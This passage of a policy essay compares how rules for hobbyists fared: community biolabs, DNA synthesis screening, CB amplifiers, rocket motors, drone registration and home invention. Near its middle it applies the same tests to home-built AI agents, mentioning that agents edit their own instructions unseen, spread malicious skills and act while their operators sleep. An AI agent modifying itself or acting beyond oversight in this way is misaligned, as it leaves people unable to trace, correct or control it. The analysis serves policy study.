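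A milder proposal was a "soft" safety licence for people without an institution, modelled on the amateur radio licence. KQED's *If You're Scared About DIY Bio Labs, Read This Story* (2016) reports that the idea was under consideration around the time of a 2016 workshop on community laboratories. The workshop found that self-regulation was working well so far but that an "unfortunate incident" would become more likely as the hobby grew. A licence could teach beginners safe practice. It would do less to restrain Zayner, who already had the training, and officials can't find a home laboratory by tracing a signal, as they can a transmitter.

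Opponents of stricter rules reply that some hobbyists would keep working in secret. These hobbyists would lose the colleagues who might correct a mistake or report a threat, and officials would find them harder to reach. Zettler and colleagues add that no rule achieves perfect compliance, even among professionals. They want the FDA to explain its existing powers in plain language and build relationships with hobbyists, as the FBI has done, instead of seeking new powers.

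The argument about secrecy is strongest against rules that would close shared laboratories or make them too expensive to run. It is weaker against a short safety course, since most hobbyists would probably accept one to keep their access to equipment. It also barely applies to people who already work alone.

AI assistants could reduce the influence that community laboratories have over beginners. That influence comes partly from beginners' need for a teacher, because much laboratory skill is hard to learn from written instructions. Some companies already try to replace the teacher. Amino Labs, a Canadian company whose kits are popular with schools, tells customers to "let the kits be your mentors!" An AI model that can explain why an experiment failed could take over more of the teaching, and more people might then work at home without meeting a laboratory director. The model could also answer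 safety questions at any hour, and faster than Ask a Biosafety Expert once did, but it would have only the information the user chose to give it.

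## Can sellers keep hazardous materials from the wrong buyers?

Even a home biologist who avoids community laboratories has to get DNA from somewhere. Governments have often tried to use this kind of dependence by requiring sellers to prevent misuse that inspectors would struggle to find. The United States has done so with radio amplifiers, rocket propellant and made-to-order DNA. In each case, the rules placed some burden on honest hobbyists, and determined buyers had at least one way to get around the seller.

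### When a gatekeeper works

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A *gatekeeper* is a private party who can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as a pharmacist who won't fill a forged prescription. Kraakman gave four conditions for making this a legal duty: ordinary penalties don't deter serious misconduct, gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it, they can stop it reliably even if the wrongdoer tries other gatekeepers, and the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

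Supplier controls most often fail on reliability. A refused buyer can look for a careless or dishonest seller, use a substitute or make the thing at home. Even a small error rate matters if there are many sellers. Suppose that each seller wrongly accepts a bad order with probability *q*, independently of the others. A buyer who tries *n* of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

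If *q* is 10%, a buyer who tries ten sellers has a 65% chance of success. This assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the buyer. If sellers report suspicious orders to the police, each attempt carries a risk, and the buyer may not reach the tenth seller.

Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away, from "chaperones", who supervise a continuing relationship. A shop that sells rocket motors is a bouncer, while a company that runs an AI model for its customers could be a chaperone.

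### Amplifiers for citizens band

Citizens band (CB) is a short-range radio service that Americans can use without taking an exam. CB sets operate near 27 MHz, and in the 1970s they were limited to 4 watts. The number of licensed CB operators grew from fewer than 800,000 in 1974 to more than 14 million in 1978, according to ARRL's comments to the FCC (2016). Many operators attached external amplifiers, which raised their power far above the limit and disrupted their neighbours' television. The FCC cited estimates that this interference affected between 3 million and 21 million people.

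In 1975 the FCC prohibited CB stations from using external amplifiers. It also banned the sale of amplifiers that worked between 24 and 35 MHz, unless they covered four amateur bands as well. Some manufacturers then met the exception by making amplifiers that covered 7 to 29.7 MHz, but marketed them only to CB users. These models caused neighbours even more interference because they gave off stronger stray signals.

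The FCC closed this gap in March 1978 by banning the manufacture and sale of any amplifier that could work between 24 and 35 MHz. Manufacturers also needed its approval for every other amateur amplifier that worked below 144 MHz. To get it, they had to design the amplifier to need at least 50 watts of input, far more than a CB set could legally supply. They also had to keep its *gain*, the ratio of output to input power, within a limit of 15 decibels:

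$$G = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{out}}}{P_{\text{in}}}\right)$$

Fifteen decibels is a power increase of about 32 times. On its own, this limit would still have let a CB operator turn 4 watts into about 126, so preventing this depended mostly on the other two requirements.

All of these rules applied to the product, so they were simple to enforce in a shop, which did not have to judge whether a customer was an honest amateur. But they treated amateurs and CB operators alike. The banned range included the amateurs' 10-metre band, from 28.0 to 29.7 MHz, and later their 12-metre band. Amateurs could build amplifiers for their own use, or modify ones they had bought, without meeting the new standards. The rules therefore affected people who needed to buy an amplifier much more than those who could design one.

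The ARRL challenged the FCC's ban in court, arguing that it punished the wrong people. The appeals court upheld the rules in 1980, but added that it might have hesitated longer before restricting "innocent" amateurs if it had been writing the rules itself.

In 2006 the FCC lifted what it called "unnecessary restrictions" on manufacturers, allowing them to sell amplifiers for the 10- and 12-metre bands again and dropping the 50-watt minimum. It kept a narrower ban on amplifiers that boost signals between 26 and 28 MHz or can easily be modified to do so. It also kept the 15-decibel limit, without explaining why.

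The 15 dB limit on amplifier gain became more of a burden as radios changed. An amateur needs a transmitter that supplies about 47 watts to reach the legal maximum of 1,500 watts through one amplifier, but many software-defined radios supply much less. One manufacturer asked the FCC to drop the limit in 2016, arguing that "even a fraction of a watt" should be enough to drive an amplifier to full power, according to ARRL's *FCC Invites Comments on Petition to Eliminate 15 dB Gain Limit*. ARRL's *FCC Denies Expert Linears Request for Waiver of 15 dB Rule* reports that the FCC refused to exempt the company while the petition was under consideration. A minority of commenters had feared that higher gain would encourage people to exceed the power limit.

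It is hard to tell how much the 1978 ban achieved. CB interference fell sharply over the next three decades, but the ARRL points out that many CB users meanwhile moved to mobile phones and other radio services, and television viewers moved to cable and satellite. The ARRL was arguing against the rules, so it had a reason to prefer this explanation, though both changes would have reduced interference even without a ban. Illegal amplifiers remained in use. The FCC was still receiving complaints about overpowered CB stations in 2006, and in 2013 it fined an Alaskan $500 for using an illegal amplifier, according to ARRL's *FCC Fines CBer for Operating Illegal Transmitter With Linear* (2013).

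### Rocket propellant as an explosive

Large hobby rocket motors mostly burn ammonium perchlorate composite propellant (APCP), a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidiser. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) included APCP on its annual list of explosives. According to a student's summary of the later lawsuit, *Tripoli Rocketry Assoc., Inc. v. United States Bureau Of Alcohol, Tobacco*, the bureau wrote to Aerotech, a motor manufacturer, in April 1994 that APCP was legally an explosive because it was on the list.

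This classification brought the motors under the same law as blasting supplies. Sellers needed a federal licence, and from May 2003 every buyer needed a licence or permit, even to buy within their own state. Applicants had to send fingerprints and a photograph and pass a background check. The cheapest permit covered only six purchases a year. Permit holders had to keep records, open their storage to inspectors and store motors in a locked container, called a magazine, that met federal standards. A flyer could avoid the storage requirement by buying a motor at a launch and using it that day, but still needed the permit.

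Small motors were exempt if they held no more than 62.5 grams of propellant. A gram of APCP delivers roughly 2 newton-seconds, so the threshold was about 125 newton-seconds, which is a G motor, and so the exemption covered most model rockets but not high-power ones. For some years it had a weak legal basis, because ATF had deleted the old exemption for toys and, through an administrative error, failed to add the 62.5-gram threshold (Federal Register, 2009). Hobbyists had to rely on a letter ATF sent to their lawyers in 2000, until ATF wrote the threshold into its regulations in *Commerce in Explosives* (2006).

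The NAR and Tripoli sued in 2000 over the classification of APCP and the bureau's refusal to exempt sport rocket motors altogether (Walton, 2004, *Tripoli Rocketry Ass'n v. United States Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms*). Judge Walton ruled for the bureau on the classification, and the clubs appealed.

The case depended on how fast the propellant burns. Federal law defines an explosive as something whose primary or common purpose is to "function by explosion". The bureau argued that APCP qualifies because it *deflagrates*, meaning it burns very rapidly, though more slowly than a material that detonates. But ordinary fuels burn too, so the bureau needed a way to tell deflagration from mere burning. In February 2006 the appeals court found, in *Tripoli Rocketry Association Inc v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco Firearms and Explosives*, that the bureau had never explained what standard it was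 using. Judge Edwards sent the question back without deciding whether APCP was an explosive. The permit rules stayed in force, and within a week the bureau published its *Hobby Rocket Motors Questions and Answers Update* (2006) to explain the ruling to hobbyists.

That October the bureau reaffirmed its decision, this time with a threshold for the burn rate. The clubs submitted evidence that APCP can burn more slowly than the threshold. In March 2009 Walton ruled that the bureau had dismissed this evidence without giving a reason, and struck down the classification. *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2009) gives the reasons for cancelling it outright: the clubs had waited nine years, the bureau had already had a second chance, and the change did not appear to pose "any serious threat to the public's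 health or safety". The bureau could still try again with a better explanation or ask Congress for a new law.

In July 2009, ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* told the trade about the decision. Flyers no longer needed a federal permit or a storage magazine for motors that contained only APCP. They still needed club certification to buy the larger motors, and fire codes still applied. Sellers therefore kept checking whether customers could fly a large rocket safely, which the federal background check had never covered.

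The classification probably did little to prevent bombings. Federal law exempted limited amounts of the gunpowders sold to shooters, so a would-be bomber had an easier option than rocket motors. The two clubs' members, about 9,000 people according to the student's summary, also had no record of such crimes that might have justified treating them as a risk. The number of flyers the permit rules drove away is less clear, because nobody counted those who quit or never moved up to larger motors.

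### How a DNA company screens an order

A customer orders a piece of DNA by entering its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, on a company's website. The company makes the molecule and ships it. Biologists use such pieces to make medicines, crops and vaccines, but someone could also order part of a dangerous virus. Screening an order involves checking both the sequence and the customer.

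Software first compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. The current American standard applies to orders of 50 or more *nucleotides*, the units that the letters represent. A stretch of 50 has

$$4^{50} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

possible spellings, so an exact match is almost never a coincidence. However, dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous. Someone with training in biology has to look at it.

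In the customer check, the company verifies the buyer's identity and considers whether they have a plausible reason to want the material. It may ask about the buyer's employer, laboratory or project. If the answers don't resolve a concern, the company can refuse the order and report it. A university researcher can answer such questions easily, but a hobbyist ordering the same harmless sequence from a home address may not be able to. This is one reason community laboratories are useful to their members.

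Testers have posed as customers to see how well sellers screen orders, and some sellers have filled orders they should have stopped. Publishing detailed results could help the wrong people choose a seller. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, includes this kind of secrecy, which it calls "strategic ambiguity", among its four goals for 2030. The other goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to identify worrying sequences in realistic tests, and for legitimate customers to get genetic material cheaply and easily.

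### Sixteen years of American policy

The US government started with voluntary guidance for sellers of synthetic DNA, which the Department of Health and Human Services published in 2010. A group of companies, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, adopted a common screening protocol. But screening takes staff and time, so companies that skipped it could charge less.

In April 2024 the Biden administration tried to use federally funded purchases to influence sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA. The White House science office (OSTP) set out what sellers should do in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy only from companies that followed the framework. Companies mostly vouched for their own compliance.

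President Trump ordered a revision on May 5, 2025, and gave the science office 90 days to produce it. The deadline passed with no new policy, leaving a path forward that *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls "uncertain". In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the office had completed the revision, according to Legis1 (2026).

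The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test screeners and suppliers itself, and verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

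The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This moves the manufacturer's role from turning away the wrong buyers, which Kraakman calls being a "bouncer", to something closer to monitoring customers after the sale, as a "chaperone" would.

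A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One person's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases. The threat of losing funding doesn't deter a hobbyist who has no grant.

王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that biosecurity experts generally welcomed the policy but pointed out its limits. Drew Endy of Stanford saw the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do everything the policy requires of it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT found some important terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States, doesn't cover machines already in use and doesn't address the many ways to alter DNA without ordering it.

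### What is binding in December 2026?

The new purchasing duty is official policy but hasn't yet taken effect. The government will phase it in over 340 days, and it will be fully in force in October 2027. The 2024 framework is no longer in effect, but the department's voluntary guidance, revised in 2023, remains. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the new policy will supersede the relevant parts of that guidance only once the policy is fully in place.

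No federal rule requires an American company to screen a private hobbyist's order, either now or after October 2027. Separate laws restrict anyone's possession of certain dangerous pathogens. Many companies screen every customer voluntarily, and Esvelt hopes the policy will encourage more to do so, since running two sets of checks may be more trouble than running one. A company that sells only to private customers has much less reason to screen them.

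Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. The House bill, introduced on August 31, is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a law, wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

Unusually, many of the companies that would have to obey the law want it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June whose signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The manufacturers have a commercial motive as well as a public one, because a universal rule would raise the costs of rivals that don't screen. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that economies of scale under such a rule would also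 make screening cheaper per order. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit, among the risks lawmakers need to manage.

Britain also relies on advice. The government published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024, and a later government policy paper confirms that it is voluntary. In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that ministers were planning tighter controls. The plan would require suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and to report suspicious activity, according to Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026).

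In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding screening duties for sellers as part of the Biotech Act. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares a mandatory rule with voluntary guidance and with conditions on EU research funding. It describes current screening practices as uneven. Foreign sellers may follow American rules anyway. Hopkins argues that companies everywhere will want access to American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would.

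### California's warning label

California chose a much lighter rule for gene-editing kits. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 180 in 2019, less than two years after Josiah Zayner's public injection, and the law took effect in January 2020. Anyone who sells a "gene therapy kit" in California must say on the package, and on their website before the customer pays, that the kit is not for self-administration.

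The law doesn't require the seller to check who the customer is or to refuse anyone. The warning it requires might make a curious beginner reconsider, while placing almost no burden on a school that wants a kit for a biology lesson. It would not have stopped Zayner, whose own company sold such kits and would have had to print the warning.

### Suppliers, substitutes and honest buyers

The three controls on sales differ in how many sellers a government had to supervise, how easily a buyer could avoid them and what they cost everyone else:

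| | CB-capable amplifiers, from 1978 | Large rocket motors, until 2009 | Made-to-order DNA, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller had to do | Stop making and selling the product | Sell only to permit holders | Screen the order and the customer |
| Suppliers | Many, some of them set up to serve illegal users | A few specialist manufacturers and their dealers | Dozens of companies in many countries |
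| Ways around the control | Illegal sellers, home building, modified amateur equipment | Home-made propellant; easier materials for anyone planning a crime | Sellers that don't screen, older machines, other laboratory methods |
| Burden on honest buyers | No new amplifiers for one or two amateur bands until 2006 | Background check, permit and approved storage | Small for institutions, larger for people without one |

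Controlling a product does little if the people it is meant to stop can easily get something else. This limited the value of controlling rocket motors, even though they had the fewest suppliers and by that measure should have been the easiest to control. The amplifier ban targeted a more common offence, and each illegal amplifier it kept off the market prevented some interference. But amplifiers are not hard to build, and the FCC struggled to define what it was banning. Its rules covered kits as well as finished amplifiers but never made clear when a set of electronic parts became a kit.

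Of these materials, DNA best meets Kraakman's conditions. The possible harm is far greater, punishment after an outbreak would come too late, and making long stretches of DNA from scratch is still difficult without a company or a specialised machine. The weakest point is the number of sellers, because if most companies screen well but a few don't check at all, a buyer only has to find one of those few. A rule covering the whole market is therefore much more useful than one covering most of it.

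Such a rule would burden honest home biologists most. A seller that earns perhaps a hundred dollars from a good sale and fears penalties for a bad one has good reason to refuse any customer who takes time to check. A university post or business address is a poor test of whether a person can handle bacteria safely. Hobbyists would be better off if the law gave them another way to prove they are legitimate, as club certification does for people who want to buy large rocket motors.

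Sellers also have more influence over customers who have to keep buying from them. A biologist who orders DNA by post, for example, must place a new order for each new sequence.

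## When do hobbyists stop obeying the rules?

In the 1970s, getting a citizens band (CB) radio took only one trip to a shop. Millions of Americans bought one, and so many ignored the rules that the government eventually stopped requiring a licence. Small drones reached a mass market about forty years later. Officials had better tools for identifying drone owners, but it is still unclear how many hobbyists comply. Both cases help explain why rules that radio amateurs and rocket clubs mostly follow can fail in a hobby that grows quickly.

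### The CB boom

The FCC created a citizens radio service in 1945 but had issued only 40,000 licences by 1958, when it opened frequencies that suited cheaper sets. GAO's audit for Congress, *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), reports 1.1 million licences at the end of 1974 and 1.5 million six months later.

Truck drivers helped start the CB radio boom. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the United States adopted a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, and truckers used CB to warn each other about speed traps (The Christian Science Monitor, *CB radio*). Films and songs then made it fashionable. Monthly licence applications rose from 23,000 in January 1973 to 513,000 in January 1976 (Bradley, *Citizens Band Radio Digest*, 1976). Americans bought more sets in 1976 than in the previous 28 years combined (AP, *CB Radio Guide*, 1977). When the FCC increased the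 channels from 23 to 40, shops still had large stocks of the older sets and cut their price from at least $80 to as little as $30.

The CB licence required no exam, so it worked more like a registration. An FCC examiner could spend only about two minutes on each application. Many buyers began transmitting before their licences arrived, and in 1976 the FCC gave in and let applicants transmit as soon as they had posted the form. Quello (1976), an FCC commissioner, admitted in *C B Radio* that the post office had returned between 5,000 and 6,000 licences, often because the address was wrong or the person had moved.

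The FCC also did little to tell people what the rules were. In 1975 a copy of the regulations cost $5.35, more than the $4 fee for a five-year licence. An FCC official later said that many violators "were not bad people" and had simply plugged in a radio and copied what they heard.

### Four teams for a whole country

In the year to June 1975 the FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB, more than half of its complaints about radio interference. The most common violation it cited was failing to give a call sign. Operators used names like Bootlegger and Mule Skinner instead, so engineers had to find them by taking bearings on their signals, which could take an hour for a single offender.

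The FCC planned thirteen travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four. Each team spent a few evenings in a city, then counted violations again to measure its success. The recount was often on a Sunday evening, when people used their radios differently regardless of enforcement. GAO found no lasting improvement. The work could also be dangerous. In Columbus, Ohio, an operator hit an FCC inspector and threatened to use a gun, and the city attorney declined to prosecute.

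The law even gave people a reason to avoid getting a licence. The FCC could fine licensed operators but not unlicensed ones, who normally got a warning letter for the same offence. When its staff inspected trucks with CB radios, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. Truckers were probably less likely than other users to have one, and nobody had a reliable national figure.

Criminal prosecution was possible, but Justice Department lawyers advised in February 1974 that the CB rules were "virtually unenforceable". Prosecutors and courts tended to see the violations as harmless, according to the Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020). Yet when the department prosecuted 29 truckers after FCC operations later that year, all pleaded guilty or were convicted. The government could win these cases, but it wasn't going to prosecute violators on a large scale.

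In 1983 the FCC dropped the CB radio licence. It conceded that licensing had little value relative to its cost, and expected to save more than $360,000 a year. By then the number of licensees had fallen from a peak of about 14 million to between 5 and 8 million. Violations had also fallen as casual users lost interest, which probably did more to restore order on the air than the enforcement teams had.

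The other rules stayed in force, and manufacturers had to include a copy of them with every set. The FCC still pursues some offenders. ARRL (2014) reports that the FCC proposed a $12,000 fine for an Oklahoma man who had jammed channel 19 with a continuous signal because other CB users were harassing him. An agent had traced the signal to his house, and the FCC didn't need a CB licence to find or punish him.

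### Drones get number plates

American drone registration began on December 21, 2015. It covered recreational aircraft between 0.55 and 55 pounds, including the model aeroplanes that hobbyists had long flown without registering. Owners paid $5 and marked their aircraft with a number. Failing to register could mean up to three years in prison, according to *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation.

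John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in Washington, challenged the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) registration requirement in court. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making rules about model aircraft, and in May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that registration was such a rule. On whether Congress should change the 2012 law, Judge Kavanaugh wrote in the court's opinion, *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), "Perhaps Congress should do so. Perhaps not" (quoted in Courthouse News).

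Congress restored the registration rule in a defence act that December, less than seven months later. In 2018 it repealed the 2012 ban and set new conditions for recreational flying. One is that flyers must pass a free online safety test, known as TRUST, and show proof of passing if the police or FAA staff ask for it.

The FAA then tackled the problem that had defeated the CB teams, which could hear offenders but not identify them. In 1975 the FCC had considered requiring CB sets to carry a device that identified them automatically. It expected that most sets would not have one for six to eight years, and it knew that some owners would disable it. The FAA's version, *Remote ID*, requires drones to broadcast their identity and location by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Hobbyists can buy a drone with Remote ID built in or attach a small module to an older one. Otherwise they must fly at an approved site.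 Only recognised clubs and educational institutions can apply to have a site approved, and there were 2,655 approved sites at the end of 2025.

The FAA has fully enforced its Remote ID rule since March 2024, but a drone's ID is useful only if police can look up the owner. In June, GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) reported that the local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was building a system to give police the owner's details but had no date for finishing it. Some months later, when Fox News published *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*, local police still couldn't search the database themselves.

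### How many drone pilots comply?

Nobody knows how many recreational drone pilots fly without registering. The FAA had about 323,000 current recreational registrants at the end of 2025, though its public page, *Drones by the Numbers* (2025), gave 371,334 that November. The register shrank by an average of 2,907 people a month that year. The FAA's estimates of the active recreational fleet range from 0.41 million to 1.93 million aircraft. Its annual survey misses unregistered pilots because it invites only people on the register. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, says the registration figures are "almost certainly understated" because many hobbyists don't know they have to register, but it has no count of them either.

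The safety-test figures have improved, but they don't show what share of recreational drone flyers comply. In March 2022 there were 220,891 certificates for 529,820 recreational registrations (DroneXL, 2022). By November 2025 there were more than three certificates for every registration, but certificates never expire, while registrations do. A fairer comparison is with the 1.66 million recreational registrations the FAA has ever recorded, which gives about three certificates for every four registrations. Even that total includes people who gave up flying before the test existed, and it leaves out people whose drones are too light to register, who also have to take the test.

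The FAA publishes maps of altitude limits for drones near airports. FAA-funded researchers compared Remote ID broadcasts with these maps and found that 58% of operations were above the limit, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. Some of these pilots were commercial, and some may have had special permission. The data also leave out drones that weren't broadcasting, whose pilots may well be the least careful.

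In the FAA's 2025 survey, people who flew model aircraft but not drones averaged 143 flights a year, 120 of them at flying sites. People who flew only drones averaged 26 flights a year, three of them at flying sites. Clubs can correct members they see flying badly, but they will probably never meet most drone owners.

### When does a penalty deter?

A penalty should deter someone who weighs up the consequences if

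$$p \times F > g$$

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished over some period, *F* the penalty, and *g* what the person gains by breaking the rule over the same period.

CB radio provides real figures for the left-hand side. In the year to June 1974 the FCC imposed 1,159 fines, and at the end of that year there were 1.1 million licences, so *p* was about 0.1%. It collected $55,011 in the same year, or about $47 for each fine it imposed, because it routinely reduced fines and many people never paid. The expected cost of breaking the rules was therefore

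$$\frac{1{,}159}{1{,}100{,}000} \times \$47 \approx \$0.05$$

or five cents a year.

There is no real figure for *g*, but suppose ignoring the rules was worth $10 a year to an operator, in free conversation and avoided speeding tickets. The expected fine would have had to be 200 times higher to match that. Even at the legal maximum of $500 per offender, the FCC would have had to fine one licensee in 50, or 22,000 people, each year.

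This calculation spreads the fines over all licensees, including those who obeyed. If we also assume that only half of them broke the rules, the expected fine per violator rises to ten cents. The FCC also revoked 282 licences between 1972 and 1974, but anyone who kept transmitting afterwards became one of the unlicensed operators whom it couldn't fine.

The condition also assumes that people know the rules and care only about official penalties. Many CB users didn't know them, and a rocket flyer may worry more about losing a club's field than about a fine. Adding that kind of loss gives

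$$p\,(F + L) > g$$

where *L* is the value of whatever a club, supplier or site can take away. For most CB users *L* was close to zero. REACT, a national CB organisation, had 25,000 members in 1983, when at least 5 million people held licences.

### Five tests

The hobbies suggest five questions to ask about any rule for amateurs. The first two are whether outsiders can observe the activity and whether they can trace it to a person. If they can do both, *p* is higher. The next two are whether the hobbyist must keep returning to a scarce supplier or site, and whether the community offers something it can withdraw. Either makes *L* higher. The last is whether the harm from one failure stays small, because some people will break any rule and society has to be able to live with the result.

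| | Can outsiders observe it? | Can they trace it to a person? | Must the hobbyist return to a scarce supplier or site? | Can the community withdraw something? | Does one failure stay small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur radio | Yes, by listening | Usually, by call sign or direction finding | Partly: parts are common, but everyone shares the same bands | Yes: good standing and help from other amateurs | Usually, unless it blocks a distress call |
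| Rockets | Yes at a launch, no in a garage | Usually at club launches | Yes for large motors and big fields, no for small rockets | Yes: certification, insurance and a field | Usually, though a crash can kill |
| Home biology | In a shared laboratory, rarely at home | Partly, through laboratory and order records | Partly: equipment and made-to-order DNA | Yes for laboratory members, no for people who work alone | Usually, but not with an organism that spreads disease |
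| Citizens band | Yes, by listening | Slowly, because few users gave call signs | No: one cheap set was enough | Very little | Yes, but millions of small failures added up |
| Small drones | Yes, within sight or radio range | Partly, if Remote ID is on and police can look up the owner | Only pilots without Remote ID need a special site | Little, since most drone pilots don't use club sites | Usually, unless it hits an aircraft |
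| Home-built agents | Only what they do in public | Poorly | Yes with a commercial model, no with a downloaded one | Little | Not reliably |

These entries are judgements from six cases, and the tests don't explain everything. Outsiders could hear violations on CB as easily as on amateur radio, yet CB was chaotic. Home biology is hard for outsiders to observe but has had no known disaster, partly because the work is difficult. Difficulty keeps a hobby small, and a small hobby is easier to supervise. CB lost that protection when anyone could buy a set for $30, and OpenClaw never had it.

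The entry on observing agents reflects how little of their work is public. Anyone can read a blog post or a code submission, but an email reaches only its recipient, who may not realise that an agent wrote it. Nobody outside the house sees the agent edit its instructions or build a new tool, so an inspector in the street would learn less about it than they could have learned about a CB station.

An agent's operator is hard to trace because a post leads only to an account. The website hosting the account may have an email address or network records that police could request, and a commercial model's supplier may have payment details. But someone the agent has harmed can't see any of these, so MJ Rathbun's operator could stay anonymous.

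Agent builders differ more in how much they depend on a supplier than members of any other hobby in the table. Those who rent a commercial model need its supplier constantly, while those who download an open-weight model no longer need the supplier, like CB users who have bought a radio. A large open-weight model may still require rented hardware, and the hardware's owner could then cut the agent off.

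The community around home-built agents has few privileges it can withdraw from people who break its rules. A marketplace can delete a skill or close an account, and a software project can reject an agent's code. None of these measures stops the agent, because its scaffold keeps running on its owner's machine. MJ Rathbun, for example, moved on to other projects.

Many agent failures stay small; one Automaton, for example, never earned anything. But an agent can repeat a mistake all night while its operator sleeps, and one malicious skill can reach every user who installs it. By contrast, a CB operator with an illegal amplifier disturbed the neighbours' television only while transmitting.

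## What have the rules cost in invention?

A rule that hobbyists obey can still do harm if it stops them from making something useful. This harm is harder to see than a crash or a jammed distress call because an invention nobody made leaves no record. The evidence comes from surveys of how much people invent at home and from a few hobbies in which inventions or closures followed a rule change.

### How many people invent at home?

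Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, studies people who invent things for their own use. *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2010) reports the first national survey of them. Interviewers tried to reach 7,629 British adults by telephone and got answers from 1,173. Of these, 365 said they had created or modified a product or software in the past three years.

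The researchers then removed anyone who could have bought the same thing or had made it for a job. They also read the remaining descriptions and excluded cases such as installing a software upgrade, which left 104 people. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 6.1% of adults (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 7.5%), or nearly 2.9 million people, were inventors.

Most of the projects were small. On average, people spent 4.8 days and £101 on their latest one. For example, one person put an edge around a piece of wood to stop a dog's bowl from sliding across the kitchen. Only 2% of the inventors had protected their invention with a patent or similar right, and 17% knew of someone else who had adopted it.

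*Household Innovation and R&D* (Sichel and von Hippel, 2020) compares surveys from ten countries, in which the share of inventors ranges from 1.5% in China and South Korea to 9.6% in Russia. The American figure is 5.2%, or 11.7 million people, based on 1,992 replies to 25,200 questionnaires. The paper estimates that American households put $44 billion of time and materials into inventing in 2017, about 11% of what businesses spent on research and development. This estimate is rough because it extends a single 2010 survey by seven years and measures what people put in, which may be far from what their inventions were worth.

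A few household inventions have been very important. Sichel and von Hippel cite a study of whitewater kayaking which found that kayakers themselves developed 63% of the sport's 54 most important product innovations. People with type 1 diabetes have built an artificial pancreas that thousands now use, although a fault in its insulin control could kill the user.

The surveys count inventors, so they can't show how many people a rule has stopped. Since most of the inventions are minor, the loss from a strict rule depends mainly on whether it stops the rare important one. In both the British and American surveys, about nine in ten inventors worked alone, so a rule that lets people build only through a club would affect most of them.

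### Across the Atlantic on 200 metres

Long-distance short-wave radio is the best-known discovery that people credit to a restriction on hobbyists. The Radio Act of 1912 kept most American amateurs at 200 metres or below, where engineers expected signals to die away quickly. According to the historian Yeang (2022), in *Ham Radio and the Discovery of the Ionosphere*, this expectation came from measurements that engineers had summarised in the Austin–Cohen formula. In its usual form, the formula weakens a signal over a distance *d* by a factor of

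$$e^{-0.0015\,d/\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where *d* and the wavelength *λ* are both in kilometres. Connecticut and Scotland are about 5,000 kilometres apart. Over that distance, the factor leaves 14% of the signal at 15,000 metres, a typical wavelength for commercial stations, and about one part in six million at 230 metres.

American and British amateurs tried anyway. In February 1921, 25 American stations transmitted on 200 metres over three nights. None of the roughly 250 people who signed up to listen heard them, according to the Radio Club of America's *RCA Proceedings* (2021). The ARRL organised a second test that December, with longer transmissions. It also sent Paul Godley, an American receiver designer, to listen from a tent in a Scottish field with a 1,300-foot antenna.

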